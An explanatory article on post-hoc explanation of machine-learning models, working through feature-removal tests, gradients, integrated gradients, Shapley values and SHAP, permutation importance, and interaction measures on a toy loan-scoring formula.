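# Post-hoc explanation of machine-learning models by input sensitivity and by a second AI

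## What a post-hoc explanation is

In machine learning, a post-hoc explanation is an account of what a model's outputs depend on, produced after training without changing the model. In interpretability by design, the developer instead considers only models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, saw post-hoc explanation as attractive in practice because it doesn't require giving up predictive accuracy. However, a post-hoc explanation often doesn't show how the model works.

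Some post-hoc methods change the inputs, one at a time or together, and measure how the output changes. Others use a second AI, which may imitate the model being explained (the target model), experiment on it or read its internal states.

### The model as a function

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic on them and outputs a number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write this as f: X → R, where an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a list of d numbers and f(x) is the single number to explain. The inputs may be the columns of a loan application, the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a numerical coding of the words in a sentence. When a model sorts things into several categories, f is its score for one of them. A language model, which produces text one word or word fragment at a time, can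 be described the same way if f is the score of one candidate for the next word.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers used in its arithmetic, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out every parameter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how odd it is by the standards of other sciences that researchers know every parameter of a neural network exactly, can compute its output for any input and can intervene anywhere in the calculation, yet still do not understand its behaviour.

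A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, points out, and no person can follow them all. A neural network is also hard to interpret because none of its parameters belongs to any one input. In a weighted sum, the weight on income gives the effect of income. In a network, the income figure feeds into many intermediate numbers, each of which also mixes in debt and the other inputs, and later layers combine those numbers again to produce the output. One parameter on its own therefore reveals almost nothing about the effect of income. Even weighted sums need some care. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

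A toy model helps to pin down the vocabulary. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f = 20A + 10B + 40AC,

where A stands for steady income, B for low debt and C for a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The last term multiplies A by C, so the guarantor counts only for an applicant with steady income. One particular applicant has all three and scores 70. With three yes-or-no inputs, the model's entire behaviour fits in eight rows.

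| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |

Nobody has a formula this readable for a large model, or the full table, which would need more than a billion rows for just thirty yes-or-no inputs. An explanation method has to work from a small selection of rows, or from some examination of how the model computes them. Two methods that select differently can disagree about the same prediction even if neither has made a mistake.

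### Features, baselines and edits

A feature is an input, or part of an input, whose effect someone measures, such as a column in a table, a word, or a patch of an image. The person explaining the model chooses the features, and can use patches of a photograph even though the model receives it as pixels. An attribution is a number that represents the part of the output credited to one feature. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one well-known way to compute attributions.

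An explanation is local if it concerns one output, such as why an applicant scored 70, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole body of data, such as what a lender rewards. In a town where hardly anyone has steady income, a global summary would rank the guarantor as nearly irrelevant, which would badly mislead the applicant who scored 70. A local explanation, in turn, may not apply to other inputs, even very similar ones. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive.

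To measure what a feature contributes, one has to choose a baseline, which is the input or data that stands in for the feature when it is absent. In the loan table, a 0 will do. The choice is harder for most models. A photograph, for example, must give the model a number for every pixel, even those treated as absent. The usual substitutes, according to Sarpong and Commey, are zeros, the population average, values from the training data, or something that suits the material, such as a blurred copy of the image or a paraphrase of the sentence. The choice of baseline changes the question. "Why 70?" can mean "why 70, and not the score of someone with none of the three?" or "why 70, and not what the average applicant gets?", and these may have different answers.

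A counterfactual edit is a specific change to the input, made to see whether the output changes. For example, one might remove the guarantor, run the model again and compare the two outputs. The result is a plain fact about the model, which is why *Methods Overview* rates such explanations highly for justifying individual predictions. It is more cautious about attribution methods, which add a layer of estimation.

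A post-hoc explanation describes only the model. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet. The input is useful because wet ground carries information about today's weather. Changing this input changes the forecast, even though wetting the ground would not affect tomorrow's weather.

Methods also differ in what access they need to the target model. Some need only its outputs, so the explainer can submit inputs and observe the results, as a customer of a commercial AI service can. These methods work on any type of model. They change a sample of data, collect the model's predictions on the changed data and aggregate them. Other methods also use the model's internals, such as its parameters, its activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) and its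 gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly).

The advantage of looking inside a model is often speed. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that a gradient method can score every feature after one or a few passes through the network, whereas changing features one at a time takes more runs as the number of features grows. So a method may look inside the model and still be used to answer a question about its inputs.

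### What "why did it say that?" can mean

Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This prediction can be explained in three ways. One explanation is that changing the asthma entry in a patient's record would change the predicted risk. Another would trace how the model combined that entry with the rest of the record to calculate its output. A third is that hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died, so training on this data led the model to associate asthma with lower risk.

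These answers are compatible, and a person may need only one of them. A hospital considering the model for triage needs the answer about training, because if it used the model, patients marked as low-risk would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. Knowing that asthma mattered would give the hospital a good reason to look for that answer, but would not provide it.

Zhang and colleagues divide the field the same way, into attribution to input features, internal components and training data, and argue that the separate research communities apply much the same techniques to different objects. *Position* (2026), a paper on explanation and causality, likewise separates how a model transforms inputs into outputs from how its internal mechanisms function. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) is stricter, treating the function from inputs to outputs as the subject of a "what" question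 and reserving "why" for regularities in the environment, including the environment the system learned from. By that standard, a list of important inputs does not answer a why-question. Following the advice in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that researchers be clear about the level at which they offer an explanation matters more than the terminology.

The distinction matters because each question needs its own evidence. Changing the inputs shows which ones mattered, but not what computation the model did. One program for the loan score might multiply A by C. Another might check for steady income first and look at the guarantor only if the applicant has it, and a third might look up the answer in the eight-row table. All three give the same scores, so changing A, B or C can't distinguish them. For the question about training, the direct test is to remove an example from the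 training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Repeating this for every example takes a great deal of computation.

Methods that change a model's inputs are used to find which inputs mattered. Methods that use a second AI to imitate the model or experiment on it mostly do the same. A second AI that reads the model's activations comes closer to explaining how the model computed its output. None of these methods is mainly used to find what in training caused an output.

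### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflated the two, and illustrated the problem with a thought experiment. A system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users believe the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

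A system like that is useful without being faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore lists utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals) as a separate quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

Asking an expert whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. A loan officer might well accept that a guarantor helps every applicant a little, even though in the table an applicant with only a guarantor scores 0, the same as an applicant with nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the right explanation would already understand the model and not need one. They worried that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation,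 would take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there will always be an input on which it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a degree, which may be high for one task or region of inputs and low for another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for explaining which inputs mattered, and a single explanation could be faithful in this sense to all three of the loan programs above.

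### Origins

Scientists studied complicated models by changing their inputs long before machine-learning researchers did. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs influence its output, has roots in the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computing power became available. One of its central ideas is to split a function into parts that depend on fewer inputs. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, trace this idea to work by Hoeffding in 1948. It underlies the sensitivity indices that Sobol published in 1990, and they say machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the idea without giving full credit.

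By the mid-1990s, neural-network researchers were trying to turn trained networks into if-then rules. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) cites examples from 1994 and 1995 of two approaches. One translates the network unit by unit and needs full access to it, and the other uses only its inputs and outputs. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) describes Craven's Trepan algorithm, which took the second approach. Trepan queried the trained network and built a decision tree from the outputs. The tree is an early surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target model's outputs.

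Molnar and colleagues counted papers and web searches and found that interest in explanation rose sharply around 2015, a few years after a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Most of the attribution methods now in common use date from the 2010s. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to mark influential pixels in 2013, and Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images with grey squares in 2014. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, appeared in 2016, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, appeared in 2017.

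By then, researchers had also proposed having a second AI do the explaining. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. He cautions that its explanations might not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, even if they seem plausible. Since about 2023, researchers have given more of the work to large language models, including investigator agents, which choose their own tests, run them on the target model and report their conclusions.

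## Measuring how much each input matters

The most direct way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it and run the model again. Most other common methods are attempts to address a problem with this test that arises when features interact.

### Removing or adding one feature

Let x be the input to explain and x′ the baseline. The removal effect of feature i is

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

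This method measures how much the output would change if one feature alone were absent. Zeiler and Fergus measured the same thing for patches of photographs by covering one patch at a time with a grey square.

The loan applicant with steady income (A), low debt (B) and a guarantor (C) scores 70 under f = 20A + 10B + 40AC. The score falls to 10 without steady income, to 60 without low debt, and to 30 without the guarantor. These drops of 60, 10 and 40 add up to 110, which is more than the applicant's total score of 70.

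One can also start from an applicant with none of the three features and add only one. Steady income then gives 20 points, low debt 10 and a guarantor 0, and these gains sum to 30.

Both totals are wrong by 40 because of the term 40AC, which adds 40 points only if the applicant has both steady income and a guarantor. Removing either one loses all 40 points, so the removal test counts them twice. Adding either one to an empty application gains none of them, so the adding test never counts them. All six numbers still describe the model correctly. An applicant whose guarantor is about to back out needs to know the 40 from the removal test, while someone with no steady income who is thinking of asking a friend to be a guarantor needs to know the 0 from the adding test.

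Neither test divides the score among the inputs. To do that, the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output and the baseline's output. This requirement is called completeness, and a method that meets it needs a rule for dividing the 40 points among the inputs.

### The gradient

The gradient for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how the output responds to a very small change in xᵢ from its current value, with the other features held fixed. If we let the loan formula accept fractions, the gradients for our applicant are 20 + 40C = 60 for income, 10 for debt and 40A = 40 for the guarantor. They match the removal effects because this model's output changes at a constant rate as any one input goes from 0 to 1, which is true of few models.

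*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example of how a gradient can mislead. A model has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x would not change the output. It would be wrong to conclude that the input doesn't matter, since raising x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

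### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the gradient all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average gradient along the path. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The attributions are always complete, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. Each attribution measures how much of the change from the baseline comes from that feature when all the features move together at a steady rate.

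For the loan applicant, the gradient for income at a fraction α of the way is 20 + 40α, which averages 40. The gradient for the guarantor is 40α, which averages 20. So income gets 40 points, debt 10 and the guarantor 20, with the 40 joint points split evenly between income and the guarantor.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at many points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact answer, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions roughly add up to the difference in outputs and to use more points if they don't. They also applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the model took the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an undesirable shortcut.

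Integrated gradients depends on inputs that may never occur. Suppose the lender's last term were 40A²C instead of 40AC. All eight rows of the table would stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so we couldn't distinguish the two models by testing them on real applicants. But integrated gradients would now assign about 46.7 to income and 13.3 to the guarantor, because the two formulas differ for applicants with half a steady income.

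### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 answer to the problem of sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game uses only whole features. Treat each feature as a player, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Bring the features in one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in v when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. With d features, the result is

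φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!.

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The loan model has three features, which can be added in six orders. In the three orders where income is added before the guarantor, income contributes 20 points and the guarantor contributes 40. In the other three, the guarantor contributes 0 and income contributes 60. Averaged over all six orders, income contributes 40 points and the guarantor 20. Low debt contributes 10 points in every order.

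| Method | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Sum | Where the 40 joint points went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to an empty application | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | To nobody |
| Removing one feature from the applicant | 60 | 10 | 40 | 110 | To A and again to C |
| Gradient at the applicant | 60 | 10 | 40 | 110 | To A and again to C |
| Integrated gradients | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 | Half to A, half to C |
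| Shapley value | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 | Half to A, half to C |

Shapley proved that only one way of sharing credit meets four conditions: completeness, symmetry, the dummy condition and linearity. Symmetry means that two features with interchangeable effects get equal credit. Under the dummy condition, a feature that never changes v gets no credit. Linearity means that a feature's attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of its attributions for each model.

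The loan model shows why only one attribution satisfies these conditions. Linearity lets us handle 20A, 10B and 40AC separately and add the results. The dummy condition and completeness give all of 20A to income and all of 10B to debt. In 40AC, income and the guarantor are interchangeable, so they must get 20 each. Sarpong and Commey describe the general proof, which breaks any v into pieces like these.

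Integrated gradients are also complete and linear, but they can disagree with Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first value is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between these answers was somewhat subjective, which seems right. The axioms narrow the options, but someone still has to choose whether to move the features together or switch them on one at a time.

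In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use a narrower form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must receive the credit its own function would receive alone. They also warn that a positive attribution from a complete and linear method does not generally mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

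SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), presents Shapley values as a small additive model of one prediction:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Several earlier methods, including the local surrogate LIME, produce explanations of this form. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only coefficients with three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals the model's output for the input in question. Missingness means that an absent feature has no impact. Consistency, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) puts it, means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

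For our applicant, g = 40A + 10B + 20C. It gives the right score for the applicant (70) and for an empty application (0). Across all eight rows of the table, it is right four times and 20 points too high the other four. For an applicant with only a guarantor, g gives 20, but the actual score is 0. Likewise, removing the guarantor would lower our applicant's score by 40 points, even though the guarantor's attribution is 20. A Shapley value is a share of the total, not a forecast of how much the score would change if the feature were removed. Interaction indices avoid some of this loss of information by assigning credit to groups of features as well as single ones.

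Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because there are 2ᵈ sets of features to consider. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, one can estimate the values by averaging over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP samples sets of features instead and fits g to the model's outputs by weighted regression, with weights chosen so that the answer would be exact if it used every set. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

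### Permutation importance

All the attributions so far concern one applicant. Permutation importance is a global measure, and it needs a dataset with known correct answers. Shuffle one column so that each person receives someone else's value, run the model again and see how much worse it does:

importance of i = average error with column i shuffled − average error before.

This measures how much the model's accuracy on the dataset depends on a feature.

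Suppose every combination of features is equally common among a town's applicants, so that half of them have each feature. Suppose also that the model's scores are all correct, so the error before shuffling is 0. Shuffling the guarantor column gives half the applicants the wrong value, but this changes the score only for those with steady income, so a quarter of all scores are wrong by 40 and the average error is 10. The same calculation gives 20 for income and 5 for debt. If only one applicant in ten had steady income, the importance of the guarantor would fall to 2, below debt, which would stay at 5, even though the model is the same.

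Because the measure is based on error, a feature can affect every output and still have no importance if using it doesn't make the predictions more accurate.

### What replaces an absent feature

A shuffled column fills the gap with a value from somebody else's record. Shapley values need a rule for this as well. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of v(S):

- **Fixed baseline.** Keep the values of the features in S and take the rest from one reference input x′.
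- **Marginal.** Keep the values in S, draw the rest from the data without regard to them, and average the outputs. Many papers call this "interventional".
- **Conditional.** Average the outputs only over cases that have the same values in S as the input. Many papers call this "observational".

For the same applicant, with the same model and the same score of 70, the Shapley values depend on the comparison:

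| Compared with | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the three, who scores 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| An applicant with only steady income, who scores 20 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| The average in the evenly mixed town, which is 25 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 45 |

Steady income gets no credit in the middle row because both applicants have it.

The choice of reference is less obvious for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image because it contains no objects and the model's score for it is near zero. Sarpong and Commey consider this almost always wrong, since black pixels can be part of what the picture shows. The formula for integrated gradients supports their objection. It multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 for any black pixel when the reference is black, so a cat's black fur would get no credit for the model's output. Sarpong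 and Commey prefer a blurred copy or an average image.

If the features are independent, it doesn't matter whether drawing some of them from the data takes the others into account. But real features are rarely independent. In a different town, half the applicants have steady income, and exactly those applicants have a guarantor. Debt varies independently, as before. The average score is 35, which leaves 35 points to divide. The marginal Shapley values are 20 for income, 5 for debt and 10 for the guarantor, while the conditional values are 15, 5 and 15.

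Computing the marginal values requires running the model on people with steady income and no guarantor, and this town has none. If the model gave these imaginary people an absurd score, the attributions would change even though no real applicant's score would. Conditional values avoid this problem, but they don't distinguish between income and the guarantor. Every applicant who has one also has the other, so the two get equal credit, even though the model gives 20 points for income by itself and none for a guarantor.

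### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) prove this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a model that outputs its first input, f = x₁. The second input, x₂, always equals x₁, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the two features share that ½ as credit. Under the conditional definition, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼. Under the marginal definition, x₂ gets 0.

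Their argument for marginal values rests on separating a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the computer. Income and guarantors may be linked in the world, but one can change a single entry in the computer and leave the others alone, so any resulting change in the output is caused by that entry. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, setting a variable by hand breaks its links with whatever normally accompanies it. Averaging over the remaining entries without regard to the changed one therefore gives exactly the marginal definition, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what causes what in the outside world.

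Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones because the conditional averages were hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal averages were the right quantity all along, and they worried about researchers trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

In experiments on linear models, using both simulated data and smartphone motion data, marginal values also came closer to the correct attributions. I would not put much weight on this result, because the "correct" attribution was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is precisely what the marginal formula gives for a linear model. The case for marginal values therefore depends on the argument about causes.

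Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each definition suits a different purpose. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they account for how features occur together. To illustrate, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. Conditional Shapley values gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it is correlated with the features that were.

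That looks like a mistake if the aim is to describe the model, but it can be useful to someone checking for bias. A lender may leave a sensitive characteristic out of its model and still rely on it through other columns, and conditional values can reveal this. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of the correlations would also reveal it.

To test how true Shapley values were to the model, they used a model of default risk and data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This result was nearly guaranteed, because marginal values measure the effect of changing one entry while leaving the rest alone. The test also assumes that applicants can change one thing about themselves without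 affecting anything else.

The more informative test, of being true to the data, used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a type of regression that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. But marginal values did about as well once the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. So a scientist may do better to change the model than the attribution method, at least when the model is linear.

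Conditional values also require estimating how the features occur together, usually with a second statistical model, and errors in that model cause errors in the attributions.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it presents correlations as effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes counting a feature's indirect effects on the output as well as its direct effect, which is all that marginal values include. If steady income helps people find a guarantor, for example, a change in income also affects the output through the guarantor. Calculating causal Shapley values requires knowing which features influence which, and often nobody does. Much of the dispute is about whether "changing the income" means changing the number on the form or changing what the applicant actually earns.

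The dispute continues. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and calculates both versions for four prediction tasks on US census data. The case for marginal values is stronger for the narrower job of explaining what a model does, and Chen and colleagues themselves recommend them for most such uses. Their drawback is that some of the evidence comes from inputs that never occur.

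### What a report has to state

"The guarantor contributed 20 points" is therefore an incomplete statement. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which they offer as a suggestion to authors and reviewers and not as an agreed standard. Half of the items determine what the number means:

- the model and the exact output to explain, such as a probability or a raw score
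- what counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display
- the baseline or reference data
- the definition of an absent feature
- the path, or the way of choosing sets of features.

The other five help a reader judge the result. They are the axioms the method satisfies, the amount of sampling and its error, a check that the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

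For the loan applicant, the first half can be stated in one sentence: these are Shapley values for the raw score, calculated over three yes-or-no columns and all six orders, with absent features set to 0 and an applicant who has none of the three as the comparison. With that information, anyone can reproduce the 20 and see why another analyst got 40.

The checklist also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output over the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they define an absent feature, and then measuring the sampling error in each. The disagreement counts as real only if none of these factors explains it.

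The worked example is a credit-risk model with 14 columns, explained by TreeSHAP with marginal values and 1,000 reference records. The calculation is exact, so there is no sampling error to report. A loan officer would most need to read the entry for known weaknesses. Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so some of the combinations of input values behind the attributions may describe applicants who are unlikely to exist.

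## Measuring the effect of inputs in combination

An attribution for a single feature can't show that two features worked together. The loan applicant's Shapley values, 40 for steady income (A), 10 for low debt (B) and 20 for the guarantor (C), would be the same if the lender's formula were 40A + 10B + 20C. Telling the lender's actual formula from this one requires measuring an interaction, an effect of several features together that differs from the sum of their separate effects. An interaction's order is the number of features involved.

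Measuring the interaction between two features takes four runs of the model, with both features, with each one alone and with neither. The interaction is the output with both, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. If our applicant keeps low debt throughout, the result for income and the guarantor is 70 − 30 − 10 + 10 = 40. The same calculation for income and debt gives 0. A positive result means that the features add more to the output together than separately, while a negative result means that they are partly redundant, like two sentences in a prompt that both contain the answer.

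A model with many features has too many combinations to test them all. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one per second. A thousand features, about the number of words on two pages, have 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples. With inputs of that size, a method can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations, so it has to assume something about the model.

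### Dividing up the variance

Sobol's indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each feature and each combination. Take the evenly mixed town, where each feature is an independent fair coin. The average score there is 25, and the variance (the average squared distance from 25) is 625. The first-order index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f),

the variance of the average output once we know xᵢ, as a share of the total. Applicants with steady income average 45 and the rest average 5. Both figures are 20 away from 25, so their variance is 400, and 400/625 = 0.64. Low debt gets 0.04 and the guarantor 0.16. These shares add up to 0.84, and the missing 0.16 belongs to income and the guarantor jointly.

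The total index also counts every interaction that includes the feature:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all features except xᵢ)] / Var(f).

The total-effect index of xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when we know every input except xᵢ. A guarantor changes the score by 40 for applicants with steady income, which gives a variance of 400, and has no effect for the others. Half the applicants have steady income, so the average variance is 200, or 0.32 of the total.

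| | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Guarantor (C) | A and C jointly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Total index | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.32 | (counted in both) | 1.16 |

If a feature's total index is higher than its first-order index, the feature takes part in some interaction. Debt's two indices are equal, so it takes part in none. The indices don't show the direction of an effect, so income would still get 0.64 if it lowered the score by the same amount. They also depend on the population as well as the model. If only one applicant in ten had steady income, the guarantor's first-order index would drop to 0.02 and its total index to 0.19. Dividing the variance this way also requires independent inputs. If exactly the people with steady income had guarantors, there would be no unique way to split the variance between income and guarantor.

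### How strongly a pair interacts

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (2008), measures how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects. It uses partial dependence, the average output after setting one or two features to chosen values for everyone in the data. With each partial dependence function F shifted to average zero,

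H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²,

where both sums run over the people in the data. For income and the guarantor, the joint function has a variance of 400 + 100 + 100 = 600, of which the interaction accounts for 100. So H² is 1/6 and H is about 0.41. For the other two pairs it is 0.

Because H is a ratio, it can be large for an interaction that has little effect on the model's output. Suppose a model's only rule is to add one point for applicants who have exactly one of two features. In the evenly mixed town, neither feature has any average effect alone, so H is 1, compared with 0.41 for an interaction worth 40 points. When ranking pairs by H, it therefore helps to look at the size of the effect as well. H also has a drawback in common with marginal Shapley values: setting feature values for everyone can create combinations that may not occur in real people.

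The Shapley interaction index keeps the original units. It applies the four-run calculation with every possible set T of other features present, and takes a weighted average:

The Shapley interaction index measures how much the joint effect of inputs i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is I_ij = Σ w(T) × [v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)], where w(T) = |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. Here d is the number of inputs, v(T) is the model's output when only the inputs in T are present, and the sum runs over every set T of inputs that excludes i and j, including the empty set.

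The answer is 40 for income and the guarantor, with or without low debt, and 0 for the other pairs. If we subtract half of that 40 from each of the Shapley values for income and the guarantor, the three single values become 20, 10 and 0, the coefficients in the lender's formula.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such indices that differ only in their weights. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every set T equally. It agrees with the Shapley version on the loan score. But if a model gave one point only when all four features were present, each pair would get 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf.

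For smooth models, the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ also measures how two inputs interact, and it equals 40 for income and the guarantor. It fails for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In *Second Glance*, Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan avoid this problem by training a second network to predict the first one's gradients and then differentiating the second network. The signs of their results matched those of SHAP interactions from a different type of model in 45.4% of cases on bank-marketing data and 50.4% on census data. They took this as validation, but randomly chosen signs would match about half the time.

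### Covering combinations with few tests

Software testers face the same rapid growth in the number of combinations. They use combinatorial (t-way) testing, in which a small set of tests together includes every combination of values of any t features at least once. This method assumes that most failures come from interactions of only a few factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) used SHAP values to examine the equivalent hypothesis about machine-learning predictions.

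Covering every combination takes far fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test covers many at once. A single test of 20 features covers 190 pairs of values. Eight well-chosen tests cover every pair of values for 20 yes-or-no features, and 14 are enough for 1,000 features. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that numerical features, such as income in dollars, have to be divided into ranges first.

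Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their collaborators adapted these ideas to explanation. When a program fails some tests, a tester can look for combinations of values that occur only in the failing tests. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020) explain a classification in much the same way, by looking for combinations of features that members of the class have and that non-members rarely or never have. *Combinatorial Methods for Artificial Intelligence* (Simos, Garn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which reptiles are the only animals in the data that lay eggs, have four legs and are not aquatic.

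A person can easily check this, but it doesn't show that a model relies on that combination. Simos and colleagues list several other combinations that only reptiles have, such as being four-legged, cat-sized and not hairy. A model that recognises reptiles might use any of them or none.

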